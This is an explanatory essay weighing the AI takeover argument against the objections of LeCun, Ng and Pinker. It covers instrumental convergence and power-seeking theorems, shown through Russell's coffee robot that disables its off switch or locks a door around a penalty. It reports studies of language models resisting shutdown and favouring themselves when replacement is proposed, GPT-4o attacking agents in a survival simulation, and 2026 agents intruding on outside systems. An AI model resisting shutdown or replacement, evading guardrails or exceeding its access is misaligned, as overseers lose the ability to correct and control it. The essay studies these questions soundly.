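# Yann LeCun, Steven Pinker and Andrew Ng on why AI will not take over from humanity

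## The takeover argument and the three scientists who reject it

AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems gain control over humanity's future against human wishes. People might die out as a result, or survive with no real say in what happens next. The idea is nearly as old as the computer. In 1951, the mathematician Alan Turing told a British audience to expect machines to take control at some stage. Most computer scientists paid the idea little attention until the 2010s, when fast progress in machine learning (training programs on data instead of writing out their rules) made the possibility seem less remote.

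Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng, two leading AI researchers, and the psychologist Steven Pinker have argued since the mid-2010s that an AI takeover is implausible. All three restated their views in autumn 2026. Their replies are easier to understand alongside the fairly specific argument they are answering.

### The argument in four steps

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, worked out the central part of the argument, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave it its best-known form in a 2014 book, *Superintelligence*. In outline:

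1. Machines come to exceed humans. Someone builds a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks.
2. The machine's goals differ from what its designers intended.
3. Most goals, including harmless-sounding ones, give the machine reasons to resist shutdown and gather resources.
4. Its plans collide with human plans, and the more capable agent succeeds. (An agent, here, is an AI system that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal.)

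In *The superintelligent will*, Bostrom (2012) argued for the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. This answers the objection to step 2 that a very intelligent machine would work out what is worth wanting. The thesis is about what is possible, so it implies that intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals, but not that any actual machine will have bad ones. Step 2 also depends on alignment, meaning making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend, being hard to get right. The usual reason for thinking so is that designers can train a system only on something they can measure. A company that rewards a chatbot for high user ratings may get one that flatters users, since flattery raises ratings too.

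Step 3 rests on a distinction between final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, and instrumental goals, which it pursues because they help with something else. Omohundro argued that advanced systems will tend to protect themselves and acquire resources unless their designers take care to prevent it. His example was a chess-playing robot, which has a reason to stay switched on even if nobody gave it the goal of surviving, because it can't win games when it is off. Bostrom generalised this into instrumental convergence, the thesis that sufficiently intelligent agents with very different final goals have reason to seek the same instrumental goals, such as survival and resources.

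A little arithmetic shows why the content of the goal hardly matters. Let *p* be the chance that the agent's goal comes about if the agent keeps running, and *q* the chance that it comes about anyway after a shutdown. Let *s* be the chance that an attempt to resist shutdown works, and *c* the cost of trying, measured on the same scale. An agent that simply maximises its chance of success has reason to resist whenever

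*s*(*p* − *q*) > *c*.

This argument does not depend on the agent having ambition or a fear of death. But the inequality also shows several ways to block the conclusion. A weak agent has a tiny *s*. If the task is nearly done, or someone else will finish it, *p* and *q* are close together. Designers might raise *c* with a heavy built-in penalty, or forbid resistance outright so that the agent never considers it. Instrumental convergence therefore gives an agent a reason to resist, but other features of the system may outweigh it. Much of the dispute is about how reliably engineers can arrange for that.

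The argument also assumes that a superintelligent AI could have final goals so stable and overwhelming that everything else it does serves them. The philosophy blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2014) pointed out this assumption in a discussion of Bostrom's book. People rarely have such goals, and someone who doubts that AI systems will have them has grounds to doubt step 3, at least in its strongest form.

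For step 4, Bostrom draws a comparison with gorillas, whose survival now depends more on what humans do than on what gorillas do. Humans gained that power because of their somewhat better brains and what those brains let them build together, not because they were stronger.

A takeover by this route needs all four steps, so a critic has to refute only one. The steps' probabilities also multiply. If each step has an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, the chance of a takeover by this route is about 41%. At 50% each, it is about 6%, which is still a lot if the outcome is permanent.

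### LeCun, Ng and Pinker

LeCun is a French computer scientist who helped to develop neural networks, the brain-inspired programs behind today's AI, when most of his field thought them a dead end. He joined Facebook, now Meta, in 2013 to set up its AI laboratory and later became its chief AI scientist, while keeping a professorship at New York University. After leaving Meta he founded AMI Labs, which the blogger Scott Alexander describes as a $3 billion company in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). LeCun set out his case in a 2019 essay for Scientific American with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, in a long 2022 paper on machine intelligence, and in the Munk Debate, a public debate in Toronto, in 2023. In an interview from his Meta years, TIME's *Yann LeCun*, he granted that working at the company "colors my opinion, to some extent".

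Ng taught machine learning at Stanford, co-founded the Google Brain research team in 2011 and the online-course company Coursera in 2012, and was chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu from 2014 to 2017. Since then he has run an AI education company and a fund that starts new AI businesses, so he has a financial stake in how freely people can build with AI. He made his best-known statement on takeover in 2015, when he compared worrying about it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. From 2023 he returned to the subject often, in his newsletter *The Batch* and in a statement to the US Senate, by then mainly arguing against regulation.

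Pinker, a cognitive psychologist at Harvard, comes from outside the field and has no AI company. He became known for his work on how the mind produces language, and later wrote popular books arguing that violence has declined and living conditions have improved. He first made his case in a short 2015 essay for the website Edge and expanded it in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, where AI takeover is one of several catastrophes he thinks people fear too much. In 2022 he debated the question with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson on Aaronson's blog.

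### Where each man breaks the argument

People often cite the three together, as if they held a common view. They don't.

Ng first objected to step 1 on grounds of timing. With his Mars comparison, he allowed that machines may one day exceed humans but argued that the day is too far off for worry to do any good now. Someone could accept every other step and still agree with him. By 2023 he had gone further and said that he could not see how AI would cause human extinction.

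LeCun accepts step 1 as a long-run forecast. He expects machines to surpass people, but not through large language models, the text-predicting AI systems behind products like ChatGPT. He told TIME that these are an "off-ramp" from the highway to truly intelligent machines. He objects to steps 2 and 3. He thinks that intelligence brings no wish to dominate, and that engineers can avoid the danger by building unbreakable limits into a system's objectives.

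Pinker objects to more steps of the argument, starting with an earlier one. He thinks the idea of superintelligence is confused because it treats intelligence as a single quantity that a machine could have in unlimited supply and then turn into unlimited power. This is an objection to both step 1 and step 4. He also agrees with LeCun that a drive for power comes from evolution, not intelligence, and he expects engineers to test and correct their machines as they do with other technology.

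The differences matter because each position is vulnerable to different evidence. Rapid progress in AI weakens Ng's original objection but not LeCun's, since LeCun expected very capable machines eventually. A trained system that resisted shutdown would be evidence against LeCun's and Pinker's claims about motives, but would have little bearing on Ng's claim about timing. There is also some tension between LeCun and Pinker, because LeCun promises safe superhuman machines and Pinker doubts that the idea of a superhuman machine makes sense.

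### How their view compares with other experts'

LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on neural networks, and both now disagree with him. Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about the dangers of AI, and Bengio began issuing similar warnings that year. In the TIME interview, LeCun says Hinton became alarmed because he rates large language models more highly than LeCun does, which made superintelligence suddenly seem near, and because he made what LeCun considers the mistaken assumption that a more intelligent entity would want to take over.

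*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Bengio's estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe as 20%, Hinton's as 10–20% and LeCun's as below 0.01%. These figures are rough, because the list draws on Wikipedia and the campaign group PauseAI, and the people on it don't all mean the same thing by catastrophe. Even so, LeCun's is strikingly low. To reach 0.01% through the four-step argument, one would have to give each step only a 10% chance or reject one of them almost outright.

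Financial interest doesn't determine which side people take, though both sides have tried to explain the split by money. The heads of several leading AI companies have themselves issued warnings. Alexander, answering the charge that AI companies invented the danger to promote themselves, points out that Hinton and Bengio gave their warnings without a post at a major AI company, while LeCun runs one and says he isn't worried. That is a decent reply to the charge, but it isn't evidence that LeCun is wrong.

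Surveys give a better idea of the field as a whole. Katja Grace led rounds of a large one in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods. Alexander gives the main results of the 2024 round. Its 1,580 respondents had all presented papers at big AI conferences, and most were academics without company ties. Over half put the chance of AI bringing about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" at 10% or more, and 72% wanted AI safety research to have higher priority.

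The figures for 2023 were lower on at least one version of the question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) records that the 1,321 researchers who answered it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is so much higher because a minority gave very high answers. It would be risky to conclude from the two rounds that alarm doubled, since Grace's team words the extinction question in several ways and the wording can shift the answer. The question also covers outcomes other than takeover, such as a plague that a terrorist designed with AI's help.

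Some researchers object to the survey as a whole. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was one of about 20,000 people invited in 2023, and he declined. He complained, in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many questions come from the perspective of people who already believe in existential risk, and that some required respondents to assume that machines will outperform humans. That is a fair criticism of those questions, because Ng disputed that assumption. It has less force against the extinction question, where anyone who thought the idea absurd could write zero. Only about one in seven of those invited took part, so worried researchers may have been more likely to answer, although Grace's team checked and found that most groups responded at similar rates.

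So the view that catastrophe is unlikely is common among researchers. LeCun's near-certainty fits the survey results less well, and opinion on policy has also moved away from him. In November, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems.

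### Why the dispute flared up in September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and gave his reasons on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage in building a language model. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* quotes his posts, in which he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". He added that people who build AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives tone this down for the press. That post alone had 24.1 million views within about two days, according to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026).

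One resignation is weak evidence about what machines will do, but people with more standing in the field backed him up. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher who was staying at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years at more than 10%, but insisted that the company was doing its best. Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher who had left OpenAI in 2021, saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026).

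The warnings also came at a bad time for the companies. In July, OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without a human directing the attack. Agents from Anthropic and Meta intruded on outside systems in other incidents that year. Within days of Coxon's resignation, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development, but the Trump administration refused. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compared five national polls from 2026 in which 55% to 77% of American adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down.

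LeCun was unmoved. In an interview published on 1 October, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), he called Amodei "deluded" and blamed the alarm partly on effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has long worried about AI. He said the agents behind the break-ins had done what people asked of them, and had got out because their sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, were "leaky and horribly designed". He considered such incidents "totally preventable".

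## LeCun and Pinker: intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate

LeCun and Pinker have argued for years that people who fear an AI takeover confuse being clever with wanting power, because the two often go together in humans. LeCun drew on this argument when he said that the agents behind the 2026 break-ins had only done what people asked of them.

### The evolution argument

Pinker (2015), in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, defined intelligence as the ability to find new ways of reaching a goal, so the goal itself has to come from somewhere else. Natural selection, which is a competition, gave humans many of their goals, including desires to beat rivals and accumulate resources. An AI system's goals are instead chosen by its designers, and Pinker saw no reason to expect it to want power unless they built that in. He accused the pessimists of projecting "a parochial alpha-male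 psychology" onto intelligence, and noted that few of them imagine AI developing "along female lines", good at solving problems and uninterested in ruling anyone.

He expanded the argument in *Enlightenment Now*, in a passage that Popular Science also published as *We're told to fear robots*. He compares fearing a robot uprising to fearing that jet planes will one day swoop down and carry off cattle because they can outfly eagles. He argues that a designed mind could just as easily resemble the shmoos, comic-strip creatures who happily barbecue themselves for people to eat.

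LeCun and Zador added evidence from animals in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American. They treat intelligence as an adaptation that, like horns or claws, can help an animal dominate others but doesn't create the urge to. Female Asian elephants are among the most intelligent animals, and they live in close cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy. The males often fight for dominance, because only the strongest get to mate. Orangutans are also intelligent but live mostly alone, and the females don't seek dominance. LeCun and Zador conclude that dominance-seeking has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence.

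Male and female elephants presumably differ little in intelligence, yet they differ a lot in how much they fight for rank. This is good evidence for the limited claim that intelligence alone doesn't produce the drive to dominate, and it is a serious objection to the view that a machine will become power-hungry simply by becoming clever.

But the main proponents of the takeover argument don't expect intelligence to bring a wish to dominate. Pinker's definition of intelligence is very close to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, and Bostrom and Omohundro worry that an AI might seek power as a means to some other goal. Such an AI could do harm without any drive to dominate, just as people have cleared much of the orangutans' forest because they wanted timber and palm oil.

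### The Facebook debate

LeCun posted the essay on Facebook in September 2019, and a public argument followed in the comments. By 10 October, The Next Web had covered it in *Why Facebook’s AI guru isn’t scared of killer robots* (2019). A transcript of the argument is titled *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*.

The main opponent was Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook. He described a hypothetical robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A human might switch the robot off before it finishes, but the robot has a button that switches off the human. Russell pointed out that the robot's best plan includes pressing the button, however small the chance that the human would switch it off.

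Suppose the coffee is worth 1, and the human switches the robot off with probability 0.1. The robot's expected value is 0.9 if it leaves the switch alone and 1 if it disables the switch first. As with Omohundro's chess-playing robot, the calculation involves no hatred, ambition or survival instinct.

LeCun gave five replies:

1. The robot's reason to protect itself disappears once it has delivered the coffee, and people can then turn it off.
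2. Only someone "unbelievably stupid" would give a superintelligent machine an open-ended objective without safeguards in it.
3. Competent designers would also keep a way of adding new terms to the objective, much as education and laws reshape what people want.
4. Physics limits even the cleverest machine, and things with no intelligence can destroy it. A virus can kill a person.
5. A second machine, built only to neutralise the first, would win if it had similar computing power, because specialised machines beat general ones.

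The first reply works for a single cup of coffee, but not for a standing task such as making money on the stock market, which is never finished. It also doesn't help during the delivery, when someone may want to stop the robot. The fourth and fifth replies are about whether people would win a fight with a hostile machine, and don't address the question of motive. Bengio, who was moderating, took Russell to be worried that the guardian machines, which would be armed, might go wrong too.

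LeCun's best answer is to put safeguards in the objective. Designers could add a penalty *k* for disabling the switch. If *d* is the chance that the human uses the switch, leaving it alone is now worth 1 − *d* and disabling it is worth 1 − *k*, so the robot leaves it alone whenever *k* is greater than *d*. When *d* is 0.1, a penalty of 0.2 is enough to reverse Russell's result, but it would be too small if the robot were misbehaving and *d* rose to 0.3. LeCun could reply that designers should make the penalty enormous, and in this example that would work.

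Actions that the designers didn't list are a harder problem. Suppose the robot can lock the kitchen door to keep the human away from the switch, and the effort reduces its reward by 0.01. Locking the door is then worth 0.99, and the penalty for disabling the switch never applies, however large it is. The designers can add a penalty for locking doors, but then they have to anticipate the next workaround before the robot finds it. They might instead forbid any action that keeps the human from the switch, which is roughly the aim of LeCun's later proposal for guardrails.

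LeCun compared Russell's robot to a car without brakes. He agreed that such a car would kill people, but asked "why would we be so stupid as to not include brakes?" LeCun had mentioned that Facebook, his employer, stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and dropped time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier. Russell's best reply was to ask why. Facebook's engineers were not stupid, but they had evidently given a system that reached billions of people the wrong objective.

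LeCun found the episode unremarkable because people had noticed bad side effects and changed the objective, as they do with laws and contracts. He also argued that machines should be easier to correct than people or companies, because engineers can edit a machine's objective directly, whereas a society can only influence its members through rewards and punishments. This is a serious point, but it depends on the machine allowing the edit. A robot whose present objective is to fetch coffee has much the same reason to avoid a new objective as to avoid a shutdown, since either may stop it from fetching the coffee.

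Zador objected to the toy example. He argued that if the robot is not all-powerful, killing people is a risky plan, because other people will retaliate. If it is all-powerful, it has endless gentler options, such as putting an impenetrable force field around its off switch. He compared the murderous plan to solving X + Y = 4 with 642 and −638, which is correct but an odd choice. Zador may well be right that violence is rarely the best plan. But he conceded the most important claim when he suggested the force field, because, as Russell answered, a robot that nobody can ever switch off is one of the outcomes that safety researchers are trying to avoid.

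LeCun also returned to orangutans. He argued that instrumental goals must drive behaviour much more weakly than built-in ones, or else non-social animals such as orangutans would try to dominate. This is a weak test, because an orangutan has little to gain from ruling other orangutans and cannot plan a conquest. It would leave them alone even if instrumental reasoning strongly motivated creatures capable of it.

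The two sides had moved closer by the end of the exchange, despite the insults. LeCun accepted that nobody can predict all the consequences of a set of incentives, and that people must therefore be able to update a machine's objectives. He said they still disagreed about the risk that someone would accidentally build a very powerful system with a bad objective that nobody could change. Bengio thought it was unclear whether researchers could solve the alignment problem, but reasonable to hope they could. He suggested that LeCun and Zador would be content with a 99.9% chance of success, but that Russell would not be when the stakes were existential.

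The forum post *Fetch The Coffee!* offered a better defence of LeCun a few weeks later. A machine built only to carry coffee is too limited to threaten anyone. A dangerous machine would be a general assistant that takes "fetch the coffee" as one request among thousands. It must work out many things that nobody told it, such as whose coffee to fetch, how much, and that it shouldn't freeze the drink to prevent spills or travel by way of Timbuktu. It would be odd if the assistant got all of this right and then concluded that killing a bystander was fine. So general intelligence may bring some safeguards without anyone adding them separately.

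Commenters on the post replied that understanding a request is different from being motivated by it. An assistant that maximises some measure of satisfied requests might know exactly what its users mean by coffee, yet the easiest way for it to score highly might be to create users who are very easy to please. Better understanding makes a machine less likely to misread people, but the objective it maximises could still be wrong.

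### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Alexander Turner, a researcher at Oregon State University, was already trying to prove a version of instrumental convergence when the Facebook debate began. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to show that the thesis doesn't depend on imagining machines as people. They cited LeCun, Zador and Pinker among those who suspected that it did.

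They worked with Markov decision processes, which are simple mathematical models of an agent acting in a world. The world has a finite set of states, each with a reward, and the agent's actions move it from one state to another. An optimal policy is a way of acting that collects as much reward as possible. They asked how often an optimal policy avoids shutdown across many different ways of assigning rewards to the states.

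In a slightly simplified version of their main example, the agent can end up shut down for good or settle in any one of three other places. If the rewards make shutdown the best of the four, swapping its reward with that of any of the other three makes that place the best instead. So every assignment of rewards that makes shutdown best has three counterparts that make staying on best. For an agent that cares about its long-run average reward, at least three-quarters of the possible ways to reshuffle the rewards make it best to avoid shutdown.

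Turner and colleagues proved that the share is at least half under fairly general conditions. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli raised that minimum to three-quarters for this example in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). The share grows with the number of options that shutdown would close off. In the video game Pac-Man, a living player can reach thousands of final situations, while a dead one can reach only the "game over" screen, so dying at once is best under perhaps one reward function in a million.

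The first paper also defines the power of a state as how well an agent could do from there, on average over many goals. If each reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the power of the shutdown state is 1/2, because the agent must take whatever reward is there. A state that offers a choice between two states to stay in has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two random numbers. Having more options is therefore valuable on average, even before the agent's goal is specified.

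These theorems answer the charge that instrumental convergence is just a projection of human psychology, but they rest on strong assumptions. The original results cover only perfectly optimal agents in finite worlds that the agent can observe completely. The word "most" treats every reshuffling of the rewards as equally likely, whereas designers choose rewards with some care. That was LeCun's original complaint, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge the point. They conjecture that such agents would gather resources at others' expense, but say they don't yet understand when power-seeking agents would disempower anyone else.

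The 2022 paper drops the requirement of optimality and covers a wide range of imperfect decision-makers, provided that someone can redirect them towards many goals. Turner now thinks less highly of the first paper. He considers optimal policies a misleading way to think about alignment, partly because a trained system does not necessarily pursue the reward that its trainers used.

He was also unimpressed by the Facebook debate, which he later called "really, really confused". He thought the essay's argument had a logical gap, because even if evolution produces a survival instinct, something else might too. He did credit LeCun and Zador with one good question: since people choose the machine's objective, why must they choose one that rewards seeking power? He thought everyone should have been debating how likely it is that seeking power is the best policy, given a particular environment and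 one's beliefs about the goals an agent may have.

The philosopher David Thorstad objects to a different part of the reasoning. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he separates three claims: that power would help an agent with its goals, that the agent will pursue power, and that it will pursue enough power to disempower humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and fairness.

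He also argues against the theorems by replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large sealed-off network of harmless states in which the agent does things like count sheep. Dreamland offers more options than the rest of the world, so by the same theorems most reward functions would lead the agent to enter it and never leave. If that prediction is sound, engineers can easily neutralise a dangerous machine. If it isn't, because a sensible agent wouldn't care about counting sheep in a thousand different ways, then counting options is a poor guide to what agents will do.

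I find this convincing against anyone who treats the theorems as a forecast. The bank example is less reassuring. Thorstad stays out of the bank because his other values outweigh the money, and whether a machine will have such values, and give them enough weight, is the alignment problem.

### Do language models act to preserve themselves?

In 2019 LeCun said that no AI system was autonomous, and that until someone had the beginnings of a design for one, people debating the risk were "arguing about the sex of angels". Researchers can now run experiments with language models that work as agents.

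The best-known experiment, which Thorstad (2026) describes in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, tested whether models resist shutdown. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen leading models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. They counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. Three of the most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. When the researchers told the models to comply with a shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% only when they told it that shutdown should override everything else.

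Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* then examined the same set-up and attributed Gemini 2.5 Pro's behaviour to a misguided attempt to finish what it took to be its main task. The model stopped resisting once the instructions made clear that complying with shutdown came first. Thorstad adds that the experiment involved no serious harm, that it was a single study of one task, and that most of the resistance came from one of the thirteen models. The last point slightly understates the problem, since o3 and GPT-5 resisted about as often as Grok 4 until they were told not to.

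People usually cite the DeepMind result as a debunking, and it does undercut the idea that these models have a general will to live. It is also what one would expect from Russell's coffee robot example. The models avoided shutdown because it would have interrupted their task, not because of any survival instinct. In most cases, a clear instruction fixed the problem. The experiment therefore seems to support Russell on where the behaviour comes from and LeCun on how easy it is to correct, at least in models of this strength and with little at stake.

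In a second experiment, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) tested whether models favour themselves when a company is thinking of replacing them. For *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, they wrote 1,000 scenarios in which a new AI system scores on average up to five percentage points higher than the current one. They gave each scenario to a model twice with identical scores, once with the model playing the system already in use and once with it playing the proposed replacement. A model showed self-preservation bias if it argued against the switch in the first role and for it in the second.

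Of the 23 models, 13 did this in more than 40% of scenarios. The rates ran from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4. Models playing the incumbent tended to bring up switching costs and risks that the scenario hadn't mentioned, then dismissed the same costs when they played the challenger. The bias was strongest when the new system was only slightly better, and it shrank when models had more time to reason. One model's rate was 76.6% in its ordinary version and 33.2% in its reasoning version. When explicitly told to accept replacement, the ordinary version still favoured itself in 32.1% of cases.

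The obvious objection is that the scenarios are contrived. No model was really about to be replaced. The researchers assigned each model a role, and it may have argued for that role as an actor or a lawyer would. Migliarini and colleagues partly tested this by asking models to judge the same cases as outsiders. Models playing the challenger mostly agreed with the outsider's verdict, but the most biased models departed from it when they played the incumbent, so equal enthusiasm for both roles can't fully explain the results. The researchers accept that they measured choices, not motives, and that some reasoning models realised they were being tested. A low score doesn't prove good judgement either. In a more realistic version of the test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 often agreed to be replaced by systems with worse results than its own.

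### Machines that learn from human writing

The evolution argument's assumption that AI inherits nothing from natural selection is only partly true of language models. They did not evolve by competing for mates and food, but they learned by predicting text written by humans, who did, and that text is full of people who fear death, protect their position and fight over resources.

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, argue that models pick up survival habits in this way. They placed models in a simple simulated world where agents move around a grid, gather energy and die when it runs out. They did not tell the agents to survive. In one test, two agents began side by side with little energy and none nearby. GPT-4o attacked the other agent in 83.3% of trials and Gemini 2.5 Pro in half of them. The two Claude models never attacked, and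 one of them, Claude 3.5 Haiku, shared its energy in 83.3% of trials. In another test, the researchers ordered agents to collect treasure that lay beyond lethal poison. GPT-4o obeyed only a third of the time, compared with every time when the path was safe, while three other models kept going despite the poison.

This evidence is suggestive but fairly weak. The percentages are all multiples of one-sixth, so there were probably very few trials. The instructions told agents that they would die without energy and listed killing a neighbour as one way to get some, so the prompt already read much like a survival story. When the researchers added one sentence saying the agent was a player in a simulation game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 16.7%. Masumori and Ikegami take the drop as a sign the original aggression was a real survival instinct. It seems at least as likely that the model was continuing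 whichever story it had been given. To show that human text was the source of the aggression, someone would also need to compare these models with capable systems that had never been trained on it.

Even so, imitation weakens the claim as Pinker and LeCun state it. Pinker contrasts minds that evolved with minds that someone designed, and a language model doesn't fit well into either group. Its developers design the training process, but much of its behaviour comes from the data. It could therefore have a human-like drive even though it didn't evolve. If a model takes the same actions either way, it doesn't much matter in practice whether it wants to survive or is only imitating someone who does.

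The more modest claim, that intelligence does not inevitably bring a drive for power, still stands. The experiments give it some support, because models of broadly similar ability behaved very differently. Human writing contains martyrs and loyal servants as well as conquerors, and later training can favour one kind of character over another.

LeCun has another answer to the problem of imitation, since he doesn't expect language models to lead to superhuman AI. The machines he has in mind would plan their actions to meet a stated objective, and needn't inherit anything from the characters in human books. But this makes them much more like Russell's coffee robot than language models are, so LeCun has to rely more heavily on his engineers to get the objective right.

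## LeCun and Pinker: advanced AI can be engineered to be safe

LeCun answered the coffee robot argument by saying that competent engineers would include brakes. In 2022 he published a design that he thinks would let them do so, and he has since defended it in talks and interviews. Pinker, who offers no design, relies on engineers' ordinary practice of testing what they build, and on the idea that a machine clever enough to seize power would also understand what people wanted from it.

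### How objective-driven AI would work

In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, LeCun (2022) sketched a machine that generates several possible courses of action, predicts the outcome of each, and carries out the one expected to best meet its objectives. He later called this approach objective-driven AI. A basic language model, by contrast, produces its answer one word at a time, without searching for the best plan.

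| Part | What it does | Fixed or learned? |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Estimates the current state of the world from sensors | Learned |
| World model | Predicts the state that each action would lead to | Learned |
| Intrinsic cost | Scores how bad a state is | Fixed |
| Critic | Estimates the intrinsic costs still to come | Learned |
| Actor | Proposes actions and searches for a cheaper plan | Partly learned |
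| Configurator | Sets up the other parts for the task at hand | Not settled |

A short-term memory also records states and their costs so that the critic can learn from them. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) left open how to build and train the configurator.

The cost of a state *s* is a weighted sum:

*C*(*s*) = *u*₁*IC*₁(*s*) + *u*₂*IC*₂(*s*) + … + *v*₁*TC*₁(*s*) + *v*₂*TC*₂(*s*) + …

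Each *IC* is a fixed term that the designers wrote, and each *TC* is a term that the critic learned. The configurator chooses the weights *u* and *v*. The system scores a plan by adding up the costs of the states it predicts along the way. LeCun insists that neither learning nor outside interference may alter the fixed terms, because otherwise the machine might drift towards bad behaviour.

Safety takes up little of the 2022 paper, but it became a selling point in LeCun's talks. In his slides for a lecture at MIT, LeCun (2023) distinguished a task objective, which measures how far the system is from its goal, from a guardrail objective, made up of "immutable objective terms that ensure safety". At Harvard the next spring, LeCun (2024) advertised machines that could reason and plan yet were "steerable and safe".

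Suppose someone asks a household robot of this kind for a glass of water while a toddler is playing on the kitchen floor.

1. The configurator sets the task, with a cost of 1 for every second until the water arrives. A fixed guardrail adds a cost of 100 for hitting a person.
2. Perception locates the glass, the tap and the child.
3. The actor proposes walking straight across the kitchen.
4. The world model predicts that this will take 10 seconds, with a 30% chance of hitting the child.
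5. The cost module scores the plan at 10 + 0.3 × 100 = 40.
6. The actor tries a route around the table, which takes 14 seconds and carries no risk. It costs 14, and the actor finds nothing cheaper.
7. The robot takes the first step of that route, looks again and replans.

Engineers have long used this method, which they call model-predictive control, to run machines whose behaviour they can describe with equations. LeCun's main change is that the system learns its world model and part of its cost function.

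This approach is attractive because designers can penalize bad outcomes without listing every action that might cause them. A guardrail against leaving people unable to use the off switch would apply whether the AI disabled the switch or locked the kitchen door, provided that its world model predicts that the locked door will keep people from the switch.

### Jet engines, gradual progress and defensive AI

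LeCun made his case to a wider public at the Munk Debate in Toronto on 22 June 2023. According to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI* (2023), the motion was that AI research and development poses an existential threat. LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, of the Santa Fe Institute, opposed it, while Bengio and the MIT physicist Max Tegmark supported it. Before the speeches, 67% of the audience sided with Bengio and Tegmark, according to *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*.

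In an interview The Hub (2023) recorded before the debate, LeCun called AI safety "just another engineering problem" and compared it to making turbojets safe. He argued that people struggle to imagine a safe human-level AI because nobody has invented human-level AI yet, so demanding a solution now is like demanding a safe turbojet in 1930.

That is a fair reply to anyone who wants a finished safety method before the machine exists, but it doesn't show that the method will arrive in time. Jet engines became safe partly because investigators could study the wreckage after a crash and engineers could fix the fault. A takeover might leave nobody able to do that. An engine also doesn't behave differently because it is on a test stand, whereas some of the models in the replacement experiments detected that researchers were testing them.

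LeCun told The Hub that superintelligence will be developed gradually and won't suddenly emerge when someone switches on a machine. He said engineers will start with systems much less intelligent than humans, keep them in a sandbox where they can turn them off, and make them smarter step by step. If it proves impossible to make a system safe, he said, "we're just not going to build it". As a precedent, he cited Project Orion, an American plan for nuclear-powered rockets that the government dropped because of the dangers.

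Tegmark was much less confident that companies would hold back. In his own interview with The Hub, he pointed out that safety-minded researchers had long advised against connecting powerful systems to the internet or teaching them to code, and that commercial pressure had led companies to do both. Project Orion is a weak precedent because nobody was making money from nuclear-powered rockets, and it is much harder to give up a profitable product that competitors also sell.

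LeCun also expects good AI to defeat bad AI. When The Hub asked about people who would use AI to do harm, he replied that good people outnumber them and have more money, so the good people will have more powerful AI. He mentioned that social media companies already use AI to take down terrorist propaganda. This is encouraging where attack and defence take about the same effort. In computer security they often don't, because an attacker needs to find only one weakness and a defender has to worry about all of them. The argument also depends on the defenders being able to control their own AI, which is the point in dispute.

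LeCun's faith in defence fits with his support for open AI models, which anyone can download. In a March 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*), he called the concentration of power in a few companies' closed systems a much bigger danger than everything else. Open models would give more people a way to defend themselves, but attackers could download them too.

LeCun made much the same case in Seoul on 12 October 2026. *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (Park, 2026) reports that he dismissed an AI takeover as science fiction and opposed calls to slow development. He said that with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets. He added that a superpowered AI can't suddenly appear and rule humanity, because AI improves gradually and in many separate fields.

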